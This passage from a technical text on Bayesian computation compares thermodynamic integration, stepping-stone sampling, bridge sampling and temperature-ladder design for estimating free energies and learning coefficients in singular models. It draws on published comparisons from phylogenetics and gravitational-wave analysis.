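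Imai tested the variance estimator on a mixture of two unit-variance normal components, using data from a single normal distribution, where the exact $\lambda$ is 0.75. Imai ran 1,000 simulations at each sample size, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampler that uses the gradient of the loss. The table gives averages, with standard deviations in brackets. The slopes use a separate chain at each temperature.

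| Estimator | $n=50$ | $n=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Variance at $1/\log n$ | 0.835 (0.138) | 0.764 (0.139) |
| Slope between $1/\log n$ and $1.1/\log n$ | 0.841 (1.023) | 0.798 (0.887) |
| Slope between $1/\log n$ and $2/\log n$ | 0.863 (0.154) | 0.777 (0.137) |
| Slope between $1/\log n$ and $11/\log n$ | 0.877 (0.109) | 0.778 (0.088) |

The variance estimator has the smallest bias, which falls from 0.085 to 0.014 as the sample grows, but its standard deviation doesn't fall. With 1,000 observations, the estimate from a single data set is typically off by 0.14, nearly a fifth of $\lambda$. The widest pair of temperatures gives a smaller spread but requires a second chain and has a slightly larger bias, while the closest pair is useless.

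Imai also tried reweighting a single chain, as Watanabe had done, but the results were much worse. At $n = 1{,}000$, the estimates from the closest pair of temperatures averaged 1.43, with a standard deviation of 0.83. These figures are hard to believe, because the reweighted slope approaches $\beta^2$ times the variance of the same draws as the gap between the temperatures shrinks, so it should nearly have matched the variance estimator. There was probably an error in that part of the computation, so the figures are not a good reason to avoid reweighting.

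Averaging over many data sets removes most of the randomness. With 100 data sets per estimate, the standard deviation at $n = 1{,}000$ falls to 0.013, while the mean stays at 0.763. Real problems come with one data set, but Imai intends the averaged estimates for the singular BIC of Drton and Plummer, which requires $\lambda$ for each candidate model under each possible true model. These values can be estimated from simulated data. For 15 pairs of candidate and true models in reduced-rank regression, Imai's averages over 100 simulated data sets were all within 0.35 of the exact values, which ranged from 5.5 to 17.5.

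### Fitting a line or a curve through several temperatures

A slope fitted through several points is less sensitive to the error in any one of them. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Ferry, Monod and Yano, 2026) reviews a method by Wei and colleagues that regresses the expected loss on $1/\beta$ over a set of inverse temperatures. The intercept absorbs $nL_n(w_0)$, and the fitted slope is a weighted average of $\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}_\beta(nL_n)$ over the range. If that quantity changes with $\beta$, as it does near the plateau or when $m > 1$, the slope depends on the range of temperatures.

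Ferry and colleagues reduce this dependence by fitting a quadratic,

$$E_\beta[nL_n] \approx a + b_1\left(\frac1\beta - \log n\right) + b_2\left(\frac1\beta - \log n\right)^2,$$

and taking $b_1$, the slope at $\beta = 1/\log n$, as the estimate. They space 12 inverse temperatures geometrically from a tenth of $1/\log n$ to ten times it, and fit only those within a factor of 4 of the centre. Four independent ladders give a standard error. As a rough measure of the error from the choice of range, they repeat the fit within a factor of 2 and take half the difference.

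The quadratic fit estimates the same quantity as Imai's estimator, so it cannot remove the finite-sample gap between that quantity and $\lambda$. In the $u^2v^2$ example with a million observations, a perfect fit would still give 0.418.

The synthetic test uses a regression on features from a small fixed neural network, with 2,000 observations and a coefficient matrix that is a product of two thin factors. When the factors and the true matrix both have rank 2, the slope, height and variance estimates agree with each other and with a Gaussian approximation to the posterior. When the factors have rank 8 and the true matrix has rank 1, the estimates are far above the Gaussian prediction and below the known value for ordinary reduced-rank regression. The exact $\lambda$ for these features is unknown in that case, so the test shows that the Gaussian approximation fails but not which estimator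 is most accurate.

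## How do stepping-stone and bridge sampling replace the integral?

Thermodynamic integration estimates the expected loss at each inverse temperature on the ladder, then uses the trapezoidal rule to interpolate between them. Stepping-stone sampling uses the same draws but needs no interpolation. It estimates the ratio of $Z$ at each pair of neighbouring inverse temperatures and multiplies the ratios together. Bridge sampling estimates each ratio using draws from both inverse temperatures, so it can handle wider gaps between them.

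### The stepping-stone identity

Take a ladder $0=\beta_0<\beta_1<\dots<\beta_K=1$ and a proper prior, so that $Z(0)=1$. Then

$$Z(1) = \prod_{j=1}^K \frac{Z(\beta_j)}{Z(\beta_{j-1})},$$

because every intermediate $Z$ cancels. Write $\Delta_j=\beta_j-\beta_{j-1}$. Each ratio is a mean under the hotter of the two power posteriors:

$$\frac{Z(\beta_j)}{Z(\beta_{j-1})} = \int e^{-\Delta_j nL_n(w)}\,\frac{e^{-\beta_{j-1}nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)}{Z(\beta_{j-1})}\,dw = E_{\beta_{j-1}}\!\left[e^{-\Delta_j nL_n}\right].$$

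With $N$ draws at each inverse temperature, and $w_{j-1,i}$ for the $i$-th draw at $\beta_{j-1}$, the estimate of the free energy is

$$\hat F = -\sum_{j=1}^K \log\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e^{-\Delta_j nL_n(w_{j-1,i})}\right).$$

No run at $\beta=1$ is necessary, since the last ratio uses draws from $\beta_{K-1}$. (A program should factor out the largest exponential before averaging, or all the weights may round to zero.)

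Xie and colleagues introduced the method to phylogenetics in 2011. Watanabe lists the same identity as the "all temperatures method", again averaging under the hotter neighbour. He notes that it needs no asymptotic theory, but calls the computation it requires "huge". The identity also works for other paths. Vitoratou and Ntzoufras show that every thermodynamic estimator on a geometric path, including the direct path between two models' posteriors, has a stepping-stone counterpart.

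We could also average under the colder neighbour, using

$$\frac{Z(\beta_{j-1})}{Z(\beta_j)} = E_{\beta_j}\!\left[e^{+\Delta_j nL_n}\right].$$

With a single step from 0 to 1, using draws from the colder neighbour gives the harmonic mean estimator, and using draws from the hotter neighbour gives the average of the likelihood over the prior. The hotter neighbour is safer because its draws usually cover the colder distribution, while the colder draws miss the high-loss parameters that dominate the mean of $e^{+\Delta_j nL_n}$.

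### Why there is no discretisation error

The product formula is exact for every ladder, even one with a single step. A coarse ladder makes the averages noisier, but with enough draws the estimate still converges to $F$, whereas the trapezoidal estimate converges to a different value.

The integral has not disappeared, though. Let $x_i$ be the losses $nL_n$ of the draws at $\beta_{j-1}$. Then

$$-\log\left(\frac1N\sum_i e^{-\Delta_j x_i}\right) = \int_0^{\Delta_j} \frac{\sum_i x_i e^{-s x_i}}{\sum_i e^{-s x_i}}\,ds,$$

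since the integrand is the derivative of $-\log\sum_i e^{-sx_i}$. The fraction is an estimate of the expected-loss curve at $\beta_{j-1}+s$, which we get by reweighting the hotter draws. So stepping-stone sampling integrates an estimated curve across the whole gap, and the integration is exact. Cameron and Pettitt (2014) use this algebra in *Recursive Pathways to Marginal Likelihood Estimation with Prior-Sensitivity Analysis* to connect thermodynamic integration with estimators that pool draws from all temperatures.

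The method also avoids the earlier difficulties at $\beta=0$. Prior draws with very large losses get weights close to 0, so an infinite prior mean of the loss causes no problem. Parameters that make the data impossible get a weight of exactly 0. In the example where half of the prior had likelihood zero, the first average includes those zeros and recovers the missing $\log 2$.

### The estimate of Z is unbiased, but its logarithm is not

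Each average is an unbiased estimate of its ratio. If the draws at different temperatures are independent, the expected value of the product of the averages is the product of their expected values, so the estimate of $Z$ is unbiased too. Zahraoui, Maturana-Russel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generalized Steppingstone Sampling* that this fails when the chains interact, as they do in parallel tempering.

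Taking the logarithm introduces a bias. The logarithm is concave, so the mean of $\log\hat Z$ is below $\log Z$ and the mean of $\hat F$ is above $F$. Let $r_j$ be the variance of the weights in step $j$ divided by their squared mean. With independent draws and small errors,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat F) \approx \frac1N\sum_j r_j, \qquad E[\hat F] - F \approx \frac1{2N}\sum_j r_j.$$

The bias is half the variance, so it is negligible once the standard error is well below 1. It is also bounded when the errors are large. With one draw per temperature, the logarithm cancels the exponential, and $\hat F$ is the rectangle sum with heights taken at the left end of each interval. More draws can only lower the expected value, so it always lies between $F$ and this upper sum.

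In the earlier Gaussian example with the ladder $(i/10)^5$, the $r_j$ sum to 0.94. With 1,000 independent draws per temperature, stepping-stone sampling has a standard error of 0.03 and a bias of 0.0005, while the trapezoidal rule stays 0.16 too high no matter how many draws we take.

(Annealed importance sampling multiplies the same weights in a different order. It takes one draw at each temperature, multiplies the weights along the sequence, and averages many such products.)

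### How many steps a singular model needs

The gamma approximation to the excess loss gives $r_j$ in closed form. Subtracting the constant $nL_n(w_0)$ from the loss multiplies every weight in a step by the same factor, so it doesn't affect $r_j$. Let $x$ be the excess loss and $\rho=\beta_j/\beta_{j-1}$. Under the hotter power posterior, $x$ follows a gamma distribution with shape $\lambda$ and rate $\beta_{j-1}$, so

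$$E\left[e^{-\Delta_j x}\right] = \left(\frac{\beta_{j-1}}{\beta_{j-1}+\Delta_j}\right)^{\lambda} = \rho^{-\lambda}, \qquad E\left[e^{-2\Delta_j x}\right] = (2\rho-1)^{-\lambda}.$$

Dividing the second moment by the squared mean gives

$$1 + r_j = \left(\frac{\rho^2}{2\rho-1}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

The learning coefficient is in the exponent, so a step that works well for a small $\lambda$ can be useless for a large one. The table covers $\lambda=10$, with $\beta$ running from $10^{-4}$ to 1 in equal ratios. The last column assumes 20,000 independent draws, divided equally among the steps.

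| Steps | $\rho$ | Relative variance $r_j$ | Standard error of $\hat F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.31 | 223,000 | unusable |
| 10 | 2.51 | 89 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 1.58 | 3.3 | 0.26 |
| 40 | 1.26 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| 80 | 1.12 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

With ten steps, the average excess loss at the colder temperature is 40% of the average at the hotter one. Fewer than 1% of the hotter draws have a loss as low as the colder average, and those few receive much of the total weight. With twenty steps, about 11% of the hotter draws have a loss as low as the colder average.

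Beyond forty steps, dividing the same number of draws among more temperatures barely improves the stepping-stone estimate. When the steps are small, $e^{-\Delta_j x}$ is nearly linear in $x$, so stepping-stone sampling and thermodynamic integration have nearly the same sampling error. Forty steps are too few for the trapezoidal rule, whose estimate would be 0.8 too high here even with exact averages.

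The standard deviation of $x$ at the hotter temperature is $\sqrt\lambda/\beta_{j-1}$, so the exponent $\Delta_j x$ varies by about $(\rho-1)\sqrt\lambda$. For the weights to have similar sizes, this must be at most about 1, which means that $\rho-1$ must shrink like $1/\sqrt\lambda$. Going from $1/n$ to 1 in steps of this size takes about

$$K \approx \sqrt\lambda\,\log n$$

steps. For $\lambda=10$ and $n=10^4$ this is 29. For $\lambda=1{,}000$ and a million observations it is 437. A regular model with 2,000 parameters has the same $\lambda$ and would need as many, so the number of steps depends on the learning coefficient and not on the parameter count.

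### Bridge sampling

Bridge sampling uses draws from both the hotter and the colder distribution, so it may handle a step between temperatures that is too large for the hotter draws alone. Bennett published its optimal form for free-energy differences in physics in 1976, and Meng and Wong gave the general statistical method in 1996.

Let $q_0$ and $q_1$ be unnormalised densities with normalising constants $Z_0$ and $Z_1$, and let $E_0$ and $E_1$ be means under the normalised versions. For any function $h(w)$ for which the integral below is finite and not zero,

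$$\frac{E_0[h\,q_1]}{E_1[h\,q_0]} = \frac{\int h\,q_0q_1\,dw \,/\, Z_0}{\int h\,q_0q_1\,dw \,/\, Z_1} = \frac{Z_1}{Z_0}.$$

The same integral appears in the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. Choosing $h=1/q_0$ gives stepping-stone sampling using samples from the hotter neighbour, and $h=1/q_1$ gives the version using samples from the colder one.

For power posteriors, choosing $h=1/\sqrt{q_0q_1}$ gives the hotter draws the weight $e^{-\Delta_j nL_n/2}$ and the colder draws the weight $e^{+\Delta_j nL_n/2}$. Each set of draws therefore only has to be reweighted to the inverse temperature halfway between the two.

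Meng and Wong showed that for independent draws, $n_0$ from the first distribution and $n_1$ from the second, the best choice is

$$h \propto \frac{1}{n_0\,q_0/Z_0 + n_1\,q_1/Z_1}.$$

This needs the ratio $r=Z_1/Z_0$ that we are trying to find, so the method starts from a guess and repeats

$$r_{\text{new}} = \frac{\dfrac{1}{n_0}\displaystyle\sum_{\text{draws from } q_0}\frac{q_1}{n_1q_1+n_0\,r\,q_0}}{\dfrac{1}{n_1}\displaystyle\sum_{\text{draws from } q_1}\frac{q_0}{n_1q_1+n_0\,r\,q_0}}$$

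until $r$ stops changing. The iteration needs no new draws or likelihood evaluations. Each term in the upper sum is at most $1/n_1$ and each term in the lower sum is at most $1/(n_0r)$, so one extreme draw cannot dominate the way it does in the harmonic mean.

The gain can be large. Take the ten-step ladder for $\lambda=10$, and suppose that we have $N$ independent draws at each end of one step. Under the gamma approximation, the relative variance of the estimated ratio for large $N$ is the number in the table divided by $N$:

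| Method | Relative variance × $N$ |
|---|---|
| Hotter draws only | 89 |
| Colder draws only | infinite |
| Both, meeting halfway | 13.5 |
| Both, with the optimal $h$ | 6.9 |

Using only the colder draws gives infinite variance whenever $\rho\ge2$. Bridge sampling requires twice as many draws for a single ratio, but a ladder already supplies draws at both ends of almost every step. Neighbouring ratios then share draws, so their errors are not independent and their variances do not simply add.

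### Pooling the draws from all temperatures

Draws from non-neighbouring temperatures also contain information about each ratio. To use them all, treat the complete set as a sample from one mixture of the power posteriors. If $N_s$ draws come from $\beta_s$, importance sampling from that mixture gives

$$\hat Z(\beta_k) = \sum_i \frac{e^{-\beta_k nL_n(w_i)}}{\sum_s N_s\,e^{-\beta_s nL_n(w_i)}/\hat Z(\beta_s)},$$

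where $i$ runs over every draw at every temperature. The prior cancels, so the formula needs only the losses. The unknown $\hat Z$ values appear on both sides, and iteration solves for them, with $\hat Z(0)$ fixed at 1. With just two temperatures, the solution is the optimal bridge estimate.

Cameron and Pettitt note that statisticians know this estimator as biased sampling and as reverse logistic regression, while physicists derive it by estimating a density of states. The second name comes from a derivation that chooses the $Z$ values by how well they predict which temperature produced each draw, although the final formula doesn't use these temperature labels.

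The draws from different temperatures must still overlap. If the temperatures split into two groups whose draws cover separate regions of parameter space, the equations cannot determine the ratio of $Z$ between the groups. Including the prior prevents this in principle, because its support contains the support of every other power posterior, but a finite sample may contain no prior draws in the region where the posterior concentrates.

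Cameron and Pettitt tested the estimator on a banana-shaped likelihood with two parameters, for which numerical integration gives a free energy of 4.154. They used only five temperatures, $(i/4)^5$, and between 125 and 12,500 draws in total, with 100 repetitions at each size. A formula for the standard error gave values that were slightly too large for small samples but close to the actual spread from 1,250 draws onwards. The formula assumes independent draws, so they recommend thinning Markov chains before using it.

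Pooling also lets us calculate other quantities with little extra computation. The same weights give the expected loss at any $\beta$ covered by the draws, so we can plot the whole expected-loss curve, which we need to estimate $\lambda$. Multiplying the weights by the ratio of a new prior to the old one gives the free energy under the new prior without another likelihood evaluation. This check on the prior fails if the new prior favours parameters that are rare among the old draws.

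### Why one bridge from a Gaussian is not enough

Bridge sampling can work without the ladder. We can fit a Gaussian to the posterior draws, use it as $q_0$ with $Z_0=1$, and estimate $Z$ with a single bridge to the posterior. This takes one Markov chain and works well when the posterior is nearly Gaussian.

The example $K=u^2v^2$ shows how little overlap is left in a singular model. With a uniform prior on the square from $-1$ to 1 and a million observations, the posterior is a narrow cross along the two axes. By symmetry $u$ and $v$ have mean 0 and are uncorrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 0.25. The fitted Gaussian is therefore a round blob, and most of it lies between the arms of the cross. The table compares this example with a regular one-parameter model by counting the draws whose noiseless excess loss, $nK$, is below 1:

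| | Prior | Fitted Gaussian | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K=w^2$ | 0.1% | 84% | 84% |
| $K=u^2v^2$ | 0.8% | 5.3% | 87% |

In the regular model, the Gaussian does as well as the posterior. In the singular model, it does better than the prior by a factor of 7 but worse than the posterior by a factor of 16.

A single bridge could work with a 5% overlap, but the overlap multiplies across independent groups of parameters. Ten independent copies of the cross make a model with 20 parameters and $\lambda=5$. In that model, about one Gaussian draw in six trillion would have an excess loss below 1 in every copy, compared with about a quarter of the posterior draws.

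### Generalised stepping-stone sampling

A ladder can start from a fitted distribution too. Generalised stepping-stone sampling, which Fan and colleagues proposed in 2011, replaces the prior at $\beta=0$ with a normalised reference distribution $g(w)$, usually one fitted to posterior draws. The intermediate distributions are proportional to

$$\left(e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)\right)^{\beta} g(w)^{1-\beta},$$

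and each ratio is the mean of

$$\left(\frac{e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)}{g(w)}\right)^{\Delta_j}$$

under the distribution at $\beta_{j-1}$. If $g$ is the prior, this is ordinary stepping-stone sampling. If $g$ is the exact posterior, the fraction equals $Z$ for every $w$, so a single draw gives the right answer. (Zahraoui and colleagues misprint the ordinary stepping-stone ratio by leaving the prior inside the mean, although their next formula omits it correctly.)

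Generalised stepping-stone sampling needs fewer steps when the reference matches the posterior more closely. In a test by Zahraoui and colleagues on a Gaussian model with 50 parameters, the exact free energy was 115.38. Thermodynamic integration needed more than 32 temperatures and ordinary stepping-stone sampling more than 16, both with 1,000 draws at each temperature. The generalised version gave 115.37 with four temperatures and ten draws at each, after 1,000 posterior draws to fit the reference. This is the best possible case because the reference and the posterior were both products of normal distributions.

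For the cross, a Gaussian reference would shorten the path, but the intermediate steps would still have to make most of the transition to the posterior. A reference that misses a distant arm or a second peak is worse, because the early chains may never find the missing region. Cameron and Pettitt found that a reference fitted at the posterior's peak clearly reduced the standard error in their banana example, but that posterior has only one peak. They suggest a heavier-tailed reference for posteriors with several peaks.

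The method has another drawback if we want the learning coefficient. Its intermediate distributions are no longer power posteriors, so their mean losses do not follow the $\lambda/\beta$ law. It can still give an accurate free energy, but not the curve from which we estimate $\lambda$.

Some models have no convenient reference distribution. *The Emergence of SARS-CoV-2 Variants of Concern Is Driven by Acceleration of the Substitution Rate* uses ordinary stepping-stone sampling and thermodynamic integration instead of the generalised method, because constraints on the virus's family tree made a reference distribution hard to construct. The analysis uses 201 power posteriors of a million iterations each and is repeated ten times, for a total of about two billion iterations per model.

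### Comparisons in phylogenetics

The published comparisons below show how the estimators behave on regular Gaussian models and on scientific problems. None uses a singular model with a known learning coefficient, and the step counts given above for singular models rest only on the gamma approximation.

According to *Make the most of your samples*, Xie and colleagues found stepping-stone sampling more accurate than thermodynamic integration on a Gaussian example. On DNA from ten green plants, thermodynamic integration needed more power posteriors to overcome its extra bias.

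The largest comparison is *19 Dubious Ways to Compute the Marginal Likelihood of a Phylogenetic Tree* (Fourment, Magee and colleagues, 2018), which computed the marginal likelihoods of fixed evolutionary trees for five data sets with 25 to 50 species. The only free parameters were the branch lengths, which numbered between 47 and 97. The reference values came from Markov chain runs that moved between trees and totalled 10 billion iterations per data set. The paper then converted the marginal likelihoods to tree probabilities and measured the error in the probability of each split (a division of the species into two groups).

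Generalised stepping-stone sampling was the most accurate of the 19 methods. Ordinary stepping-stone sampling and thermodynamic integration were slightly less accurate and about equal to each other. All three used 50 temperatures. Bridge sampling matched the accuracy of the last two with a single Markov chain, in roughly a fiftieth of the time. The harmonic mean was very poor, and averaging over the prior was the worst.

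Importance sampling was about as accurate as generalised stepping-stone sampling and about a thousand times faster. Fourment and colleagues used the posterior's peak and its curvature to fit an independent gamma distribution to each branch length, then drew 10,000 samples from the fitted distributions. These posteriors must therefore be easy to approximate with a product of simple distributions. We cannot expect that of a singular model, and the success of bridge sampling here may not carry over either.

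The scoring also misses any error that multiplies every tree's marginal likelihood by the same factor, because a tree's probability is its marginal likelihood divided by the sum over all the trees. The trapezoidal error is probably similar for trees with the same species, prior and number of branches. The tie between thermodynamic integration and stepping-stone sampling therefore does not show that they estimated the free energies equally accurately.

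### Comparisons in gravitational-wave analysis

Maturana Russel, Meyer and colleagues (2018), in *The stepping-stone sampling algorithm for calculating the evidence of gravitational wave models*, began with a 20-parameter version of Lartillot and Philippe's Gaussian model, which has $\lambda=10$ and an exact free energy of 46.15. They drew 1,000 correlated samples at each temperature and repeated the calculation 1,000 times. With four evenly spaced temperatures, thermodynamic integration was off by more than 130. Placing the four temperatures closer to the prior reduced the error to about 25. With few temperatures, stepping-stone sampling came closer to the true value but was still biased. This is consistent with the formula for $r_j$, since even with the temperatures placed closer to the prior, the middle of the three steps has a relative variance above a million, far too much for 1,000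 draws.

Their main application was a simulated signal from two merging black holes, with 15 parameters. They ran 31 temperatures, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, with 4,700 draws at each, then repeated the estimates with subsets of those temperatures. The table gives free energies, with standard errors in brackets.

| Temperatures | Thermodynamic integration | Stepping-stone |
|---|---|---|
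| 7 | 5732.79 (0.40) | 5729.48 (0.32) |
| 11 | 5732.23 (0.32) | 5730.14 (0.14) |
| 16 | 5731.80 (0.32) | 5730.10 (0.13) |
| 31 | 5731.52 (0.27) | 5730.15 (0.13) |

With 11 or more temperatures, the stepping-stone estimates agree to within 0.05. The thermodynamic estimates are still falling at 31 temperatures, as we would expect if the trapezoidal rule overestimates when there are too few temperatures. The exact answer is unknown. Nested sampling, which works through the prior by repeatedly raising a minimum likelihood, gave 5730.82 with a standard error of 0.36. This is closer to the stepping-stone result than to the thermodynamic one, but does not clearly rule out either.

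Zahraoui and colleagues applied generalised stepping-stone sampling to pulsar timing, in which astronomers search for gravitational waves in the arrival times of radio pulses. Using data from the NANOGrav collaboration, they compared two models. One included the correlations between pulsars that gravitational waves would produce, and the other had uncorrelated noise. They estimated a log Bayes factor of 5.11 in favour of gravitational waves, with a standard deviation of 1.24. NANOGrav's own estimate, from a different method, was 5.42 with an uncertainty of 4.25.

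These figures average $\log\hat Z$ over 100 runs, so the bias from the logarithm remains. If the estimates of $Z$ are unbiased and roughly log-normal, this average is too low by half the variance of $\log\hat Z$ across runs. The bias is 0.41 and 0.35 for the two NANOGrav models, so it almost cancels in the Bayes factor. For the pulsar J1713+0747, a model with an extra noise term for the gas between the stars beats the simplest model by 3.9, but the standard deviations of $\log\hat Z$ are 1.18 and 3.24. The estimated biases are therefore 0.7 and 5.2, and their difference could account for the entire lead. Averaging the 100 estimates of $Z$ before taking the logarithm would reduce the bias, but a few of the largest estimates would then dominate the average.

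## Where should the temperatures go, and what does a coarse grid cost?

Where the excess loss follows $\lambda/\beta$, the inverse temperatures should be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Even with this spacing, the trapezoidal rule overestimates the free energy by an amount that is proportional to $\lambda$ and falls with the square of the number of intervals. This assumes that the average at each temperature is exact, so that all of the error comes from the grid.

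### The trapezoidal error on the λ/β curve

Take two neighbouring inverse temperatures $a$ and $\rho a$, and write $h=\log\rho$. The trapezoidal rule gives the excess loss between them an area of

$$\frac{(\rho-1)a}{2}\left(\frac{\lambda}{a}+\frac{\lambda}{\rho a}\right)=\frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\rho-\frac1\rho\right)=\lambda\sinh h.$$

The true area is $\lambda h$, so the rule overshoots by $\lambda(\sinh h-h)$, or about $\lambda h^3/6$. A ladder with $J$ equal ratios between $1/n$ and 1 has $h=\log n/J$, and its total error is about

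$$\frac{\lambda(\log n)^3}{6J^2}.$$

With 10,000 observations, the exact error is $1.36\lambda$ for ten intervals, $0.33\lambda$ for twenty and $0.08\lambda$ for forty, compared with an area of $\lambda\log n=9.21\lambda$. If $\lambda=10$, reducing the error to 0.1 takes about 114 intervals. If $\lambda=1{,}000$ and there are a million observations, it takes about 2,100, nearly five times the 437 steps that stepping-stone sampling needs.

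This error doesn't cancel when we compare models, because the model with the larger $\lambda$ gets the larger overestimate. With twenty intervals and learning coefficients of 5 and 10, the more complex model loses an extra 1.6 log units, which changes the Bayes factor fivefold. An estimate of $\lambda$ from the area is too high by the same percentage as the area, about 15% with ten intervals and 4% with twenty.

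The Kullback–Leibler divergences between neighbouring power posteriors lead to the same formula. The trapezoidal error on an interval is half the difference between the two divergences, a result that Vitoratou and Ntzoufras credit to Calderhead and Girolami. Under the gamma approximation, the divergence from the hotter distribution to the colder one is $\lambda(\rho-1-h)$ and the reverse is $\lambda(h-1+1/\rho)$, so the error is $\lambda(\sinh h-h)$.

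The sum of the two divergences is the gap between the upper and lower rectangle sums. Over the whole ladder, this gap is about $\lambda(\log n)^2/J$, so doubling the number of intervals only halves it. With 10,000 observations and twenty intervals, the bounds are $4.3\lambda$ apart, although the trapezoidal error is only $0.33\lambda$.

The sign of the error depends on the skewness of the losses. The second derivative of the expected-loss curve is the third central moment of $nL_n$, so where the losses are skewed to the right, the curve is convex and the trapezoidal rule overestimates the integral. This is always the case when the losses follow a gamma distribution. But if the power posterior switches abruptly from one group of parameters to another as $\beta$ rises, the curve drops steeply and has both concave and convex parts, so the error can have either sign.

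### Four ladders on one curve

The integrand can fall steeply near $\beta=0$. With $K=w^2$, a uniform prior on $[-1,1]$, 10,000 observations and no noise, it falls from $n/3$, about 3,333, at $\beta=0$ to 10 at $\beta=0.05$. The free energy, measured from the lowest loss, is 4.73.

With twenty even intervals, the trapezoidal rule joins those two heights with a straight line and gives the first interval an area of 83.6 instead of 3.2. The other nineteen intervals are nearly right, contributing 1.54 together instead of 1.50, but the total is 85.1 instead of about 4.7.

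Most users therefore place more temperatures near the prior. Friel and Pettitt's ladder $(i/J)^5$ belongs to the family of power schedules $(i/J)^{1/\alpha}$, which are the quantiles of a Beta$(\alpha,1)$ distribution at $i/J$. According to *Adaptive Model-Switch Thermodynamic Integration* (Malnati, Kralj and Olum, 2026), Xie and colleagues got their best results with $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.4. Biologists often use 0.3, as in *Factors influencing estimates of HIV-1 infection timing using BEAST*, which uses 100 such quantiles. A geometric ladder can't reach zero, so it needs an extra point there.

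The table gives the trapezoidal error of each ladder with twenty intervals. The geometric ladder has points at 0 and $1/n$, then rises to 1 in nineteen steps of equal ratio. The exact free energies are 4.73 and 7.03.

| Ladder | Error, $n=10^4$ | Error, $n=10^6$ |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 80.4 | 8,328 |
| Beta(0.3, 1) quantiles | 0.47 | 7.6 |
| $(i/20)^5$ | 0.31 | 2.0 |
| Geometric, plus zero | 0.16 | 0.57 |

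The power schedules do well at 10,000 observations but get worse quickly as $n$ grows. The error of a schedule $(i/J)^c$ grows like $n^{2/c}$, which is $n^{0.4}$ for the fifth power and $n^{0.6}$ for the Beta quantiles. The error of the geometric ladder grows only like $(\log n)^3$.

A larger exponent would help with more data. Grzegorczyk and colleagues point out that Schlitter worked out the best exponent in 1991, but that his result requires knowing how the expected loss depends on $\beta$, which we usually don't. The $\lambda/\beta$ law supplies that shape. On a pure $\lambda/\beta$ curve from $1/n$ to 1, the error of a power schedule is about

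$$\frac{\lambda c^3\,(n^{2/c}-1)}{12J^2},$$

which is smallest at $c\approx0.71\log n$. That is 6.5 for 10,000 observations and 9.8 for a million. The familiar exponent of 5 is best at about 1,200 observations. Even with the best exponent, the error is 2.8 times that of equal ratios.

The geometric ladder is sensitive to its lowest positive temperature. In the example with 10,000 observations, starting the ladder at 0.001 raises the error from 0.16 to 0.72, and nearly all of that error comes from the interval next to zero. Starting at 0.000001 wastes several temperatures on the plateau, but the error is only 0.36, so it is safer to start too low than too high. This matters most with a vague prior, whose plateau can end far below $1/n$.

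### Why equal ratios are close to optimal

We can derive the best spacing for the trapezoidal rule by treating the temperatures as a density $q(\beta)$. Near $\beta$ the spacing is $1/(Jq)$, and the error on one interval is a twelfth of the spacing cubed times the curve's second derivative. Adding up the intervals gives

$$\frac{1}{12J^2}\int_0^1\frac{|E''(\beta)|}{q(\beta)^2}\,d\beta,$$

where $E(\beta)$ is the expected loss. Llorente and Martino show that the minimum is at $q\propto|E''|^{1/3}$. Under the $\lambda/\beta$ law $E''=2\lambda/\beta^3$, so $q\propto1/\beta$.

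The third moment of the loss is hard to estimate from samples, so Llorente and Martino also give a rule of thumb from earlier work, a density proportional to the standard deviation of the loss. Malnati and colleagues derive this second density from the sampling error. Suppose we take $N_j$ independent draws at $\beta_j$, where the loss has standard deviation $\sigma_j$ and the integration rule has weight $w_j$. The variance of the estimated free energy is

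$$\sum_j\frac{w_j^2\sigma_j^2}{N_j}.$$

For a fixed total number of draws, a Lagrange multiplier gives $N_j\propto w_j\sigma_j$. The weight $w_j$ is the width of the $\beta$ interval that the draws at $\beta_j$ represent, so the density of draws should be proportional to $\sigma$. Under the $\lambda/\beta$ law, $\sigma=\sqrt\lambda/\beta$, so the density is again proportional to $1/\beta$. The number of draws between $a$ and $b$ is then proportional to $\log(b/a)$, so the draws are uniform in $\log\beta$. Neither density depends on $\lambda$, so we can use either before we know the learning coefficient.

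Gelman and Meng had solved a slightly different problem, in which $\beta$ is drawn at random. The best density is then proportional to the root mean square of the loss, $\sqrt{E_\beta[(nL_n)^2]}$, because drawing $\beta$ at random adds variance. This density changes if we add a constant to the loss. If the lowest loss is in the thousands and we forget to subtract it, the root mean square is almost constant over most of the range, so the recommended density is nearly uniform there.

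Near the prior the standard deviation stops growing, so the density should level off too. In the earlier Gaussian example, the standard deviation is proportional to $1/(\beta+b)$ with $b=0.01$. Spacing $\log(\beta+b)$ evenly gives

$$\beta_i=b\left[\left(1+\frac1b\right)^{i/J}-1\right],$$

a geometric ladder shifted so that it starts exactly at zero. With ten intervals, its trapezoidal error on that example is 0.08, compared with 0.16 for $(i/10)^5$ and 1.56 for an even grid. In other models we can take $b$ to be the place where the plateau meets the $\lambda/\beta$ curve, $\lambda/(nE_0[K])$, and estimate it roughly from prior draws and a guess at $\lambda$.

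### Ladders tuned for swapping

Users of parallel tempering often choose temperatures instead to make the chains swap parameters often enough. Nabika, Nagata and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Exchange Monte Carlo*, set each new temperature so that the average swap rate stays constant. They show that this rate is twice the probability that a draw from the colder chain has a higher loss than a draw from the hotter one, and that draws from the hotter chain are enough to estimate it.

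Under the gamma approximation this probability depends only on $\lambda$ and the ratio $\rho$, so a constant swap rate again means equal ratios. It has a closed form as an incomplete beta function:

$$\text{swap rate}=2\,I_{1/(1+\rho)}(\lambda,\lambda).$$

Predescu, Predescu and Ciobanu (2004) found a law of this kind for physical systems and argued that a geometric progression is the best first guess. In *Analysis and optimization of certain parallel Monte Carlo methods*, Dupuis and Wu (2020) study the limit of parallel tempering in which swaps happen infinitely often, on targets with several wells at low temperature, and prove that a geometric sequence is always nearly optimal.

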